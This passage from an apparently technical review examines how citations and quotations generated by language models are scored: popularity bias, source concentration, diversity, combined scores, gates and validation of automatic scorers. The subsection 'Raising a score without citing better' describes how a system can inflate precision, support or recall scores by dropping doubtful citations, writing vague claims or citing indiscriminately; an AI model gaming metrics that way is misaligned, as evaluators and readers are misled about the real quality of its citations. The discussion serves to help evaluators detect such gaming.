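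| NovelQR | 3.40 | 3.75 | 3.81 |

On the two older sets, NovelQR's ranking and the GPT ranking differ by no more than 0.02 points. On QuoteR, NovelQR's ranking lowered the match rating from 3.96 to 3.86, which cancels its gain in novelty. An outside researcher could provide stronger evidence by testing the formula on passages and candidates its developers had not seen.

### Popularity of references

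For a scholarly reference, the number of papers that cite the work can take the place of search hits. Raw counts favour older papers and large fields, so an evaluator should compare each count *c* with the median *m* for papers from the same field and year:

$$p = \log_{10}\frac{c + 1}{m + 1}$$

If the median is 4, a paper with 499 citations scores 2, because 500 is a hundred times 5. A paper with 24 citations scores 0.7. The logarithm keeps one famous paper from determining a list's average. Human reference lists will usually average above zero too, since a paper that nobody cites can't appear in one. A model's score therefore means little without a human list on the same subject for comparison.

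Several studies have made such comparisons, and their results appear to conflict. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 suggest references from memory and found that it favoured highly cited work more strongly than human authors do. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025) found the same preference in 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers.

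Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, made the closest comparison with human choices. They took 1,746 papers on language processing, hid one citing sentence at a time and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of references. The works the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works human authors chose for the same purpose. The gap was largest when the sentence supported the cited work and much smaller when it contrasted the cited work with the paper's own. In the contrasting sentences, two models chose works with slightly fewer citations than the human authors' choices.

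In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this. They asked three models for 50 papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence and compared the answers with lists of important papers. The models' suggestions had fewer citations on average, so they reject the hypothesis that models tend to recommend highly cited work, although their abstract says that models do.

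The choice of comparison probably explains most of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues selected the important papers partly by their citation counts, and the papers a model suggests can hardly have more citations than the most cited papers in a field. A model may well cite work that is less famous than those papers but more famous than what an ordinary author cites. Tian and colleagues also counted any suggestion with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed the references that would show a tendency to cite obscure work.

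The study by Liu and colleagues has two weaknesses that could make the gap look too large. First, all the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the human authors could cite new work, with few citations so far, that the models had never seen. Second, the researchers dropped references that they could not find in a bibliographic database. They matched 86.7% of the human references but only 39.5 to 81.9% of the models'. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 describes famous papers more accurately, so the models' matched references may be more famous than the full set they generated.

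The missing references probably don't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest match rate of the six models and also the largest gap, at 4.45 times the human level. Models writing from memory seem to cite more famous work than human authors in the same position, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

A controlled experiment could test whether a model selects a paper more often when it is listed with a high citation count. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) gave models lists of real papers and changed only the authors' names, so that the same paper appeared sometimes with male authors and sometimes with female ones. An evaluator could vary the displayed citation count in the same way.

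### Spread over sources

Popularity scores judge one reference at a time, so they can miss a model that keeps returning to the same few moderately known papers. One way to measure this is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all citations that each source receives:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_j \left(\frac{c_j}{\sum_i c_i}\right)^2$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of times the model cites source *j*. If the model spreads ten citations evenly over five sources, each has a share of 0.2 and the index is 0.20. If one source receives six citations and the other four receive one each, the index is 0.40. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally used sources that would produce the same index, which is 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

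Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, used this index to test eleven models on 120 real papers about one machine-learning technique. Each of 120 prompts listed 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and let the model cite at most ten. The papers appeared with their real titles and abstracts, but with made-up author names, random years and no citation counts. All had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded the most famous work.

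If the models had chosen at random, the index would have been 0.0091, equivalent to about 110 equally cited papers. The models scored between 0.0120 and 0.0157, equivalent to between 83 and 64 papers. The twelve most cited papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies favoured largely the same papers, so using several models would only partly broaden the choice of sources. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration.

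The random baseline is needed because chance makes some papers more popular than others, especially in a small sample. Eight experts completed 53 of the same prompts, and their twelve most cited papers received 18.9% of the citations. The random baseline for 53 prompts is 18.7%, so the experts showed almost no shared preference. Comparing their result with 15.6% would make their citations look more concentrated than they were. On the same 53 prompts, each model's twelve most cited papers received between 24.5% and 31.9% of its citations. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the experts' result may not represent the field.

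The limit on citations also affects the result. In trial runs without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the concentration disappeared. Spread scores are therefore comparable only between models that had the same number of sources to choose from and the same citation limit.

### Diversity and overlap with other writers

A model could improve its spread by citing very little, since short lists have fewer chances to overlap. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, avoid this by multiplying spread by a measure of whether each document cites enough. They asked models to write research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, then compared these with papers that researchers published in 2026. For a set *A* of proposals, where $C(d)$ is the set of works that proposal *d* cites, citation diversity is

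$$D = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{d \in A}\min\left(\frac{|C(d)|}{\tau},\,1\right)}_{\text{sufficiency}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\left|\bigcup_{d \in A} C(d)\right|}{\sum_{d \in A}|C(d)|}}_{\text{spread}}$$

The target τ is the average number of citations in the human papers. Suppose τ is 10 and three proposals cite 10, 10 and 5 works, of which 15 are distinct. Sufficiency is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83, and spread is 15/25, or 0.60. Diversity is 0.50. Spread usually falls as the number of proposals grows because later ones increasingly repeat earlier sources. A fair comparison therefore needs sets of similar size.

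Zhong and colleagues also measure how much the proposals' citations overlap with those of the human papers. Using the Jaccard similarity described earlier for titles, they match each proposal with the human paper whose citations are most similar, and each human paper with its most similar proposal. They average the similarities in each direction, then combine the two averages the way an F1 score combines precision and recall. A set of proposals needs to cover the human literature broadly to score well in both directions.

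A model can score high on citation diversity but low on overlap with human papers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received a topic for each proposal on machine learning systems, its citation diversity was 30.8%, compared with 13.5% for the human papers. Its overlap with the human papers was 4.2%, while their overlap with one another was 20.8%. The model cited a wide range of works, but mostly not the combinations that researchers in the field used.

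The instructions can affect diversity as much as the choice of model does. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 3.0% in the same field when it chose its own topics and 14.1% when the researchers assigned them. A model may therefore score low because it keeps choosing the same subject, not because it cites too narrowly within each subject.

Diversity measures can also miss differences in content. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reference lists for 10,000 papers with the human ones. The cited works were connected to one another in much the same way in both, but the model's lists could still be distinguished by the works' titles and abstracts.

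Low overlap with human writers could mean that a model has found good sources that others missed, or that it has chosen badly. Zhong and colleagues examined the same question for research ideas by having experts review proposals without knowing which came from models. The experts gave the worst ratings to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. They did not assess individual citations, but their ratings are a reason to check that an unusual source is relevant before rewarding it.

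## Combining the measures and weighing the trade-offs

Evaluators usually want to know which system is better overall, so Xiao and colleagues take the plain average of QUILL's five scores. The table shows this average and the three scores that differ most between the models. It omits the individual scores for fit and fluency, on which the eleven models differ by at most 0.09.

| Model | Authenticity | Source match | Novelty | Average of all five |
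|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Mixture-7B-v0.2 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
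| Llama2-13B | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| QUILL's retrieval system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 share the best average among the eleven models, 0.61, even though GPT-4o scored only 0.23 for source match. Authenticity ranges from 0.46 to 0.79, but the averages range only from 0.55 to 0.61, because fit and fluency add nearly the same amount to every total and models with low authenticity tend to score high on novelty. More than half of Llama2-7B's quotations were not genuine, yet its average equals GPT-3.5-turbo's. Averaging only authenticity and source match would give scores from 0.31 to 0.55.

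Changes within one model can also disappear in the average. Qwen1.5-72B's authenticity was 0.72 with a plain prompt, 0.63 with two worked examples and 0.78 with an instruction to think step by step, but its overall average stayed between 0.58 and 0.61.

### Scores of 1.00 by construction

QUILL's own system takes its quotations from the same database used to check them, and Xiao and colleagues say this is why it scores 1.00 for both authenticity and source match. These two scores account for 0.20 of the system's 0.25 lead over GPT-4o. Novelty adds another 0.05, partly because the system ranks its candidate quotations with the same novelty formula later used to grade them. Fit and fluency together add 0.01.

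Copying citations from a checked collection is a sensible way to prevent fabrication. But a program that picked database entries at random would also score 1.00 for authenticity, so the score is weak evidence of the system's quality. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the same database, or check every system's citations against a record that none of the systems had used.

### Are the five scores independent?

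Xiao and colleagues also report the correlation between each pair of scores, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no linear relation. The strongest correlation is −0.132, between authenticity and fluency, and the other nine lie between −0.038 and +0.077. The researchers conclude that the five measures are "mutually independent".

Weak correlations do not establish independence, and authenticity and source match cannot be independent, because an invented quotation should always fail the source match. If *a* is the share of quotations that are authentic, *c* the share that match the source, and every match is authentic, the correlation between the two scores must be

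$$r = \frac{c - ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-c)}}$$

For GPT-4o, *a* is 0.79 and *c* is 0.23, so *r* is about +0.28. At the average rates of all eleven models, 0.64 and 0.17, *r* would be +0.34. The published value is −0.038. For GPT-4o's scores to correlate at that level, about 33 of its 138 source matches would have to be quotations that the authenticity check rejected. The search errors suggested earlier could cause this, and so could counting contexts that name no source as matches.

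Two other correlations are also surprisingly weak. Fit and fluency correlate at only +0.070, although both depend on how predictable the text after the quotation is. Familiar wording raises fluency and lowers novelty, yet the correlation between them is +0.002. Evaluators who plan to rely on the matrix should recompute it from the scores of the individual quotations.

### Authenticity against novelty

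The correlation between authenticity and novelty is +0.077 in the matrix but −0.70 across the eleven model averages in the table, so models that invented fewer quotations tended to offer more familiar ones.

Both correlations can be right. Differences between models make up only about 5% of the variance in authenticity among individual quotations, so a strong pattern between models can disappear when all the quotations are pooled. The correlation across models is useful for choosing a model, because it shows whether the more reliable models produce staler quotations. For choosing among individual quotations, the pooled correlation is more useful because it shows whether the genuine ones tend to be staler.

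Eleven models are weak evidence for the general pattern. The correlation of −0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to −0.17. This interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if the models were unrelated, when three belong to the Llama 2 family and three to Qwen1.5. Without the two smallest Llama 2 models, the correlation is −0.55, with an interval from −0.89 to +0.18.

The cause is also unclear. Models with a better memory for quotations may recall mainly famous ones. But QUILL's formula tends to score fabricated quotations as novel, so a model that fabricates more could score higher on novelty without knowing any unusual quotations. Evaluators could compute each model's novelty from its genuine quotations alone, and if the trade-off disappeared, that would mean the fabricated ones had caused it.

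### The same pattern in scholarly references

Naser found a similar pattern in references that ten models wrote without search. The rates below use the strict cut-off, which also counts many misdescribed works as fabricated. The last column covers only the works the databases confirmed.

| Model | Counted as fabricated | References given | Median citations of confirmed works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 3,555 | 1,036 |
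| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 3,293 | 1,133 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 8,471 | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 8,105 | 630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 7,824 | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6,802 | 359 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 7,976 | 731 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 7,745 | 743 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 8,952 | 675 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 6,834 | 362 |

GPT-5-mini fabricated references least often and cited very famous work. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated them most often, and its confirmed works had about a third as many citations as GPT-5-mini's. Typical papers in the four fields have between 50 and 100 citations, so even Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured well-known work.

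Across the ten models, the fabrication rate and the median correlate at −0.74, or −0.60 with the more lenient cut-off. This negative correlation depends on the two GPT-5 models at one end and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at the other. Among the other six, the correlation is +0.70. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, fabricated less than GPT-4o-mini but cited less famous work.

Successive models from the same company fit the trade-off, but larger and smaller models of the same generation do not. Fabrication fell and the median rose from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, while fabrication rose and the median fell from Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5. However, Llama 4 Maverick both fabricated less than the smaller Llama 4 Scout and cited slightly less famous work, as did GPT-5-mini compared with GPT-5-nano. A more capable model may therefore be able to improve on both measures at once.

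The simplest explanation for the trade-off is that a famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists in the training data, so a model has many chances to learn its details. All ten models fabricated a larger share of citations when Naser asked for recent work than for foundational work (74.1% versus 55.0% overall). Recent papers are usually cited less, but some also appeared after a model's training ended, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fame.

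Selective citation is another possible cause. The GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as the others, and Naser suggests that they may cite only when they are confident. A model that leaves out doubtful references will tend to keep the famous ones.

The mix of tasks could exaggerate the GPT-5 models' advantage. The overall fabrication rate was 41.7%, lower than the rate for either kind of request, so the total must include other references. Naser also had the models choose five papers from a supplied list, where fabrication should be rare. If that task accounts for the difference, it produced at least 24% of all references. A model that wrote few references from memory would have a larger share of its references from the lists, which would lower its overall rate.

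### Averages and gates

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two systems. System A's quotations are fresh but often fabricated, while system B's are more reliable but more predictable.

| System | Authenticity | Source match | Fit | Novelty | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.650 | 0.598 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.580 |

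A has the higher arithmetic mean, although at least 40% of its quotations are invented or unverified and at least 70% fail the source match. But B moves ahead if the weights of authenticity and source match rise only from 0.25 to 0.27 each and the other two fall to 0.23.

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which penalises low scores more. A still scores higher than B, because each system has one score of 0.30 and the formula penalises B's familiar quotations as much as A's wrong attributions.

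Counting only quotations that are authentic and match their source reverses the ranking, putting B ahead of A. The share that passes both tests cannot exceed the lower of the two scores, so it is at most 30% for A and 60% for B. It also cannot be less than the sum of the two scores minus 100%, which is 50% for B, so B's share is higher than A's in every case.

The evaluator can then score fit and novelty among the quotations that passed. If both systems kept their average fit and novelty on these, A would score 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.26 and B 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. A would probably score lower, since much of its novelty may come from quotations it invented.

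The order of the calculation also matters. If the evaluator takes the geometric mean for each quotation before averaging, a fabrication scores 0 whatever its fit and novelty, so the mean works as a gate. The table instead takes the geometric mean of each system's averages, so a fabrication's fit and novelty can still count towards the system's score.

Combining gates also compounds the errors of their tests. If each test wrongly rejects 10% of good citations and the errors are independent, 81% of the good citations survive two tests and 66% survive four. A gate therefore suits faults that make a citation unusable and that a test can detect reliably, which is usually true of fabrication but not true of a lack of novelty.

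### Multiplying faithfulness by recall

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, multiplies two scores, faithfulness and recall. A model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each based on a real paper. Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that an entailment model judged their sources to support. Recall is the share of the real paper's references that the brief also cites, which differs from ALCE's recall.

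Chaganti compared the first draft with drafts repaired in three different ways, and with a version in which the model received the real paper's references instead of searching.

| Version | Faithfulness | Recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Unsupported claims removed | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Citations reassigned | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |
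| Real paper's references supplied | 0.289 | 0.565 | 0.163 |

Removing unsupported claims acts as a gate inside the system. It raised faithfulness by more than half but cut recall by almost a third, so the product of the two barely changed. The faithfulness score alone would have made the system look much better. Chaganti concludes that no repair beats the first draft on this product. All three repairs score slightly higher, though 63 questions may be too few to confirm such small gains.

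A product should also be reported with its components. The first draft and the version with supplied references have almost the same product for opposite reasons. The first mainly needs a better search, while the second needs to make better use of its sources. The version with supplied references also had a citation precision of 1.00 because it could cite only papers that counted as correct, which is also why QUILL's system scored 1.00 for authenticity.

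One score can improve without lowering another. In a separate test with longer briefs, Chaganti showed the model the first 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of the first 400. Faithfulness rose from 0.446 to 0.581, while recall stayed near 0.40.

### Raising a score without citing better

Developers who train or select a system on one of these scores may raise that score without making the citations more useful. Citation precision, for example, rises when a system drops its less certain citations. If an answer makes ten claims with one citation each, and seven of the citations are good, keeping only the four surest could raise precision from 70% to 100% but lower recall from 70% to 40%.

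Fabrication rates have the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated references at more than twice GPT-5-mini's rate, but it also supplied 6,023 confirmed references, compared with GPT-5-mini's 3,149. A researcher who checks every reference anyway might prefer the longer list. Requiring the same number of references from every model, or reporting the number of confirmed references beside the rate, would make the comparison fairer.

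A system can raise its recall by citing more, and *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) measures how much it could gain. The paper presents a program that summarises several documents and ties every sentence of the summary to passages in them. A reader can therefore always find a passage, but the passage may not support the sentence. For statements with evidence in at least two documents, the program raised recall from 38% to 64%.

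Guan tested how far indiscriminate citing could raise this score with a control that adds a passage from the second-highest-scoring document to every citation, whether or not the passage supports the statement. A real improvement has to score higher than this control. Guan also reports precision and the number of cited words or word pieces per claim, since both would reveal a system that simply cites more text.

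Vaguer claims are easier to support. Many sources back "Mandela valued education", but few back the claim that he called it a powerful weapon at the launch of a South African education channel in 2003. A system that writes only vague claims can score near 100% for support while telling the reader little. The evaluator can guard against this by listing the facts a good answer should contain and counting how many appear.

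Longer quotations tend to raise support scores and lower word-for-word accuracy scores. A longer quotation is more likely to contain the evidence for a claim, so a model can raise its support score by quoting a whole page. But each extra word is another chance of a mistake. If a model copies each word correctly with a probability of 99.9%, a 20-word quotation is perfect 98% of the time and a 200-word one 82% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the typical quotation length with both scores.

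Famous quotations raise a system's authenticity and source-match scores because databases contain them and models have memorized them well. A system could answer every request about education with the same Mandela quotation and pass both checks each time. Counting the distinct quotations it offers across many prompts would reveal this repetition. To compare systems more fairly, the evaluator can group quotations by popularity and compare authenticity scores within each group.

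Citing a prestigious domain raises the source-quality score even when the cited page is useless. Counting source quality only for citations that pass the support test removes the incentive to cite such pages.

### What readers and judge models reward

Developers often train models on preferences, meaning judgments about which of two answers is better. If people or judge models reward the look of a citation, training can reinforce the same shortcuts. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined this with 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by researchers who could open the cited sources. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as

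$$D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the citations that go to source *i*. Five citations to five different sources give a diversity of 2.32, and so do ten citations that use each of the five twice.

The researchers preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. When an answer's advantage in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its advantage in number of citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points. Because the analysis holds diversity constant, the second result probably reflects a dislike of repeated citations more than of additional sources.

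In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, the effects had the same directions, at +11.7 and −6.5 points. People in this set also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citation markers did not match the reference list.

Four judge models evaluated the same answers without access to the sources. On the larger set, they rewarded diversity more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, but the effect of the number of citations varied between models. Skywork, a model trained to predict preferences, penalised answers with more citations by 12.8 points and Llama penalised them by 2.1, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear effect. None of the four clearly penalised mismatched markers.

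Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair from the smaller set. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses among the references reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was statistically significant for only two judges. The swapped links led to the wrong papers, so these judges are a poor substitute for checking the links.

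*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the general public, collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. For a sample of about 800 conversations, it also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Users preferred answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285) and, almost as strongly, answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273).

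The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. In Hou and colleagues' study, the judges were researchers who compared answers to scientific questions, and the analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity. Search Arena's users asked about anything they liked and may rarely have opened the links. Both analyses are correlational, so neither shows that adding or removing citations would change a vote.

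User preference is also a poor guide to source quality. Miroyan and colleagues found that users tended to prefer answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to reject those citing Wikipedia. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news.

Models can learn people's citation preferences. For *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had people label 6,000 sentences by whether they wanted a citation there, and trained models on the labels. This could help a model cite where readers want evidence, but the labels do not show whether a citation supports its sentence. Developers who train on preferences should therefore first exclude citations that do not support their sentences. Otherwise, training on votes like those in Search Arena would reward irrelevant citations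 almost as much as good ones.

### Settings for a speechwriting aid and a clinical tool

How strict a gate should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a citation is sound, $L_w$ the loss from using a wrong one and $L_m$ the loss from rejecting a good one. Using the citation is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{L_w}{L_w + L_m}$$

If a misquotation in a speech does nine times as much harm as missing a good line, a speechwriting aid should offer a quotation only when it is at least 90% likely to be correct. The threshold rises to 99% for a clinical tool if a wrong citation does 99 times as much harm as a missing one. The settings below apply this reasoning to each measure.

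| Measure | Speechwriting aid | Clinical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Gate | Gate, with an exact match to the guideline |
| Source match | Gate | Gate, including the edition and section |
| Source quality | Best available record of the wording | Approved, current guidelines only |
| Support | Only if the quotation serves as evidence | Gate, with every detail supported |
| Fit | Minimum standard | Must apply to the patient in question |
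| Novelty | Main basis for ranking | No weight |

For the speechwriting aid, the gate should use a transcript where one exists, so that a speaker quoting Mandela on education gets the words he used in 2003.

Quotations should meet a minimum standard of fit before they are ranked. Zhang and colleagues tested several similarity thresholds on 50 retrieved candidates per passage. A threshold of 0.7 left 18 quotations on average, with a match rating of 4.5 out of 5. Raising it to 0.9 improved the rating to 4.7 but left only 1.3 quotations, which gives a writer hardly any choice. A threshold of 0.5 kept almost all the candidates, but the rating fell to 4.3.

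Novelty can receive most of the weight in scoring the remaining quotations, as it does in NovelQR. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights to the kind of writing. A speechwriter could give popularity more weight for a ceremony where the audience should recognise the words, while novelty deserves more weight if the audience has heard many speeches on the same subject.

The clinical tool should be scored on both the strict certified claim rate and the share of necessary facts that its answers contain. Without the second measure, a tool could pass by answering only easy questions. Current support judges have not been shown to be 99% reliable. In the clinical study, human annotators confirmed 30 "fully supported" verdicts, which are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. The tool should therefore show clinicians the quoted passage next to each claim.

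The tool should also not silently delete a claim that fails. If an answer recommends a drug and warns against using it in pregnancy, and only the warning fails the support test, deleting the warning makes the answer more dangerous. The tool should mark the warning as unverified, or withhold the whole recommendation until someone has checked it.

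## Validating the scores

Before reporting any of these scores, an evaluator should compare it with human ratings, test it on the kind of data being scored, estimate its uncertainty and hold constant everything that can change between runs. The order matters because a narrow margin of error is of little use if people disagree with the score.

### Agreement with human raters

To test QUILL's scores, Xiao and colleagues drew five samples from each of 21 writing scenarios, 105 in all, and had professors in the relevant fields rate them. The ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.75 for contextual fit, 0.72 for fluency and 0.71 for novelty. With 105 samples, the 95% confidence interval for contextual fit is about 0.65 to 0.82. If these figures are right, the automatic scores reflect much, but far from all, of what the experts valued.

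The same table gives a correlation of 1.00 for authenticity and for source match. Xiao and colleagues treat these two as objective facts, and the experts mainly rated the other three, so the 1.00 was assumed rather than measured. An evaluator could test it by having people trace a sample of quotations to their sources without seeing the program's results.

In all seven categories, the correlation is exactly 0.03 lower for fluency than for fit, and exactly 0.04 lower for novelty than for fit. In law, for example, the correlations are 0.83 for fit, 0.80 for fluency and 0.79 for novelty, and in academic writing they are 0.67, 0.64 and 0.63. With only about 15 samples per category, the differences between separately calculated correlations should vary much more from one category to another. The overall figures follow the same pattern, so they too deserve caution until someone checks them against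 the original ratings.

The samples also came from the test contexts, where a human writer had already chosen a quotation. If the experts rated those quotations, nearly all would have been genuine and reasonably apt, so the correlations would not show how the scores perform on fabricated quotations, which the novelty formula tends to overrate.

Zhang and colleagues collected more ratings for NovelQR. Three experts graded 500 pairs of passage and quotation from 1 to 5 for match and novelty. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for match and 0.76 for novelty. These values describe the average of three raters. If $r_k$ is the reliability of the average of *k* raters, the reliability of a single rater is

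$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

which gives about 0.59 for match and 0.51 for novelty. One expert's opinion is therefore a weak standard for either quality, and an evaluator should have at least two or three people rate each item.

GPT-4o's grades correlated with the experts' averages at more than 0.79. This is a good result, because noise in those averages would limit even a perfect judge to about 0.90 for match and 0.87 for novelty (the square roots of 0.81 and 0.76). The correlation is evidence for GPT-4o as a judge, but not for NovelQR's novelty formula. Zhang and colleagues also used the experts' ratings to calibrate the judge, so its agreement with experts on new pairs could be lower.

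A judge that can tell a good quotation from a bad one may still be unable to rank two systems that score as closely as NovelQR's ranking and the GPT ranking did on the older test sets. To validate such a close comparison, raters would have to compare the two systems' quotations directly.

### Scorers that fail on new data

Agreement with people on one set of data does not guarantee agreement on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers on claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by their evidence. They measured each scorer's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random supported claim gets a higher score than a random unsupported one. Ties count as half:

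$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the supported claim and $s^-$ that of the unsupported one. Suppose that two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

Word overlap is the simplest of the eight scorers. MiniLM and MPNet are embedding models that compare whole texts, and the blend combines MiniLM with word overlap. BERTScore compares the meanings of individual tokens. MNLI and FEVER are entailment models trained on different data, and MiniCheck is built to check claims against documents.

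| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| MiniLM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MPNet | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Blend | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| MNLI model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
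| FEVER model | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The MNLI model is the best scorer on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but it does little better than chance on the long answers of LFQA. BERTScore is second to last on AttributedQA and best on LFQA. On ExpertQA, no scorer exceeds 0.62, so none would be reliable there.

Long answers alone do not explain the MNLI model's failure on LFQA, since it is the best scorer on HAGRID, whose answers are also long. The length of the evidence may matter more, because HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations while LFQA's averages 321 words, but letting the model read twice as many tokens did not help. The model also scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and only 0.60 on ExpertQA, although their evidence is similar in length. Not all entailment models fail on LFQA, where the FEVER model reached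 0.72.

Choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets can give very poor results on a new one. Ding and colleagues tested this strategy on the first four datasets, all from one benchmark, by holding out each in turn. The table below reconstructs the choices from their AUROC values.

| Dataset held out | Best average on the other three | Its AUROC on the held-out set | Best AUROC there | Loss |
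|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The average loss is 0.17. It would have been only 0.04 if the evaluator had always used MiniCheck, but knowing that would have required results from all four datasets. MiniCheck is still a sensible scorer to try first, as it did best on 6 of the 17 datasets in the wider audit, more than any other scorer. On eight further datasets, four different scorers came first, and the MNLI model ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

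The right scorer also depends on the task. Ding and colleagues gave some of the scorers a sentence and had them pick out its source passage from among distractors with similar wording. MPNet chose correctly 93% of the time and an entailment model 59%. A model that measures similarity can find the related passage more easily, but a passage can be similar to a sentence without supporting it.

### What a judge model adds

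Ding and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on 120 claims sampled from each of the four datasets. It scored 0.92 on AttributedQA, 0.88 on LFQA, 0.79 on GenSearch and 0.73 on ExpertQA. It avoided the collapse on LFQA and did much better than the other scorers on ExpertQA, although BERTScore scored higher on the full LFQA and GenSearch sets.

The judge cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers, and its answers can vary between runs. It also gave no usable score for 72 of the 480 claims. Excluding those claims could inflate its results if they were the difficult ones. Giving each a neutral 0.5 lowers the four results by 0.02 to 0.03. However, the prompt cut the evidence to 1,500 characters, shorter than the typical LFQA passage, so the judge might do better with the full text.

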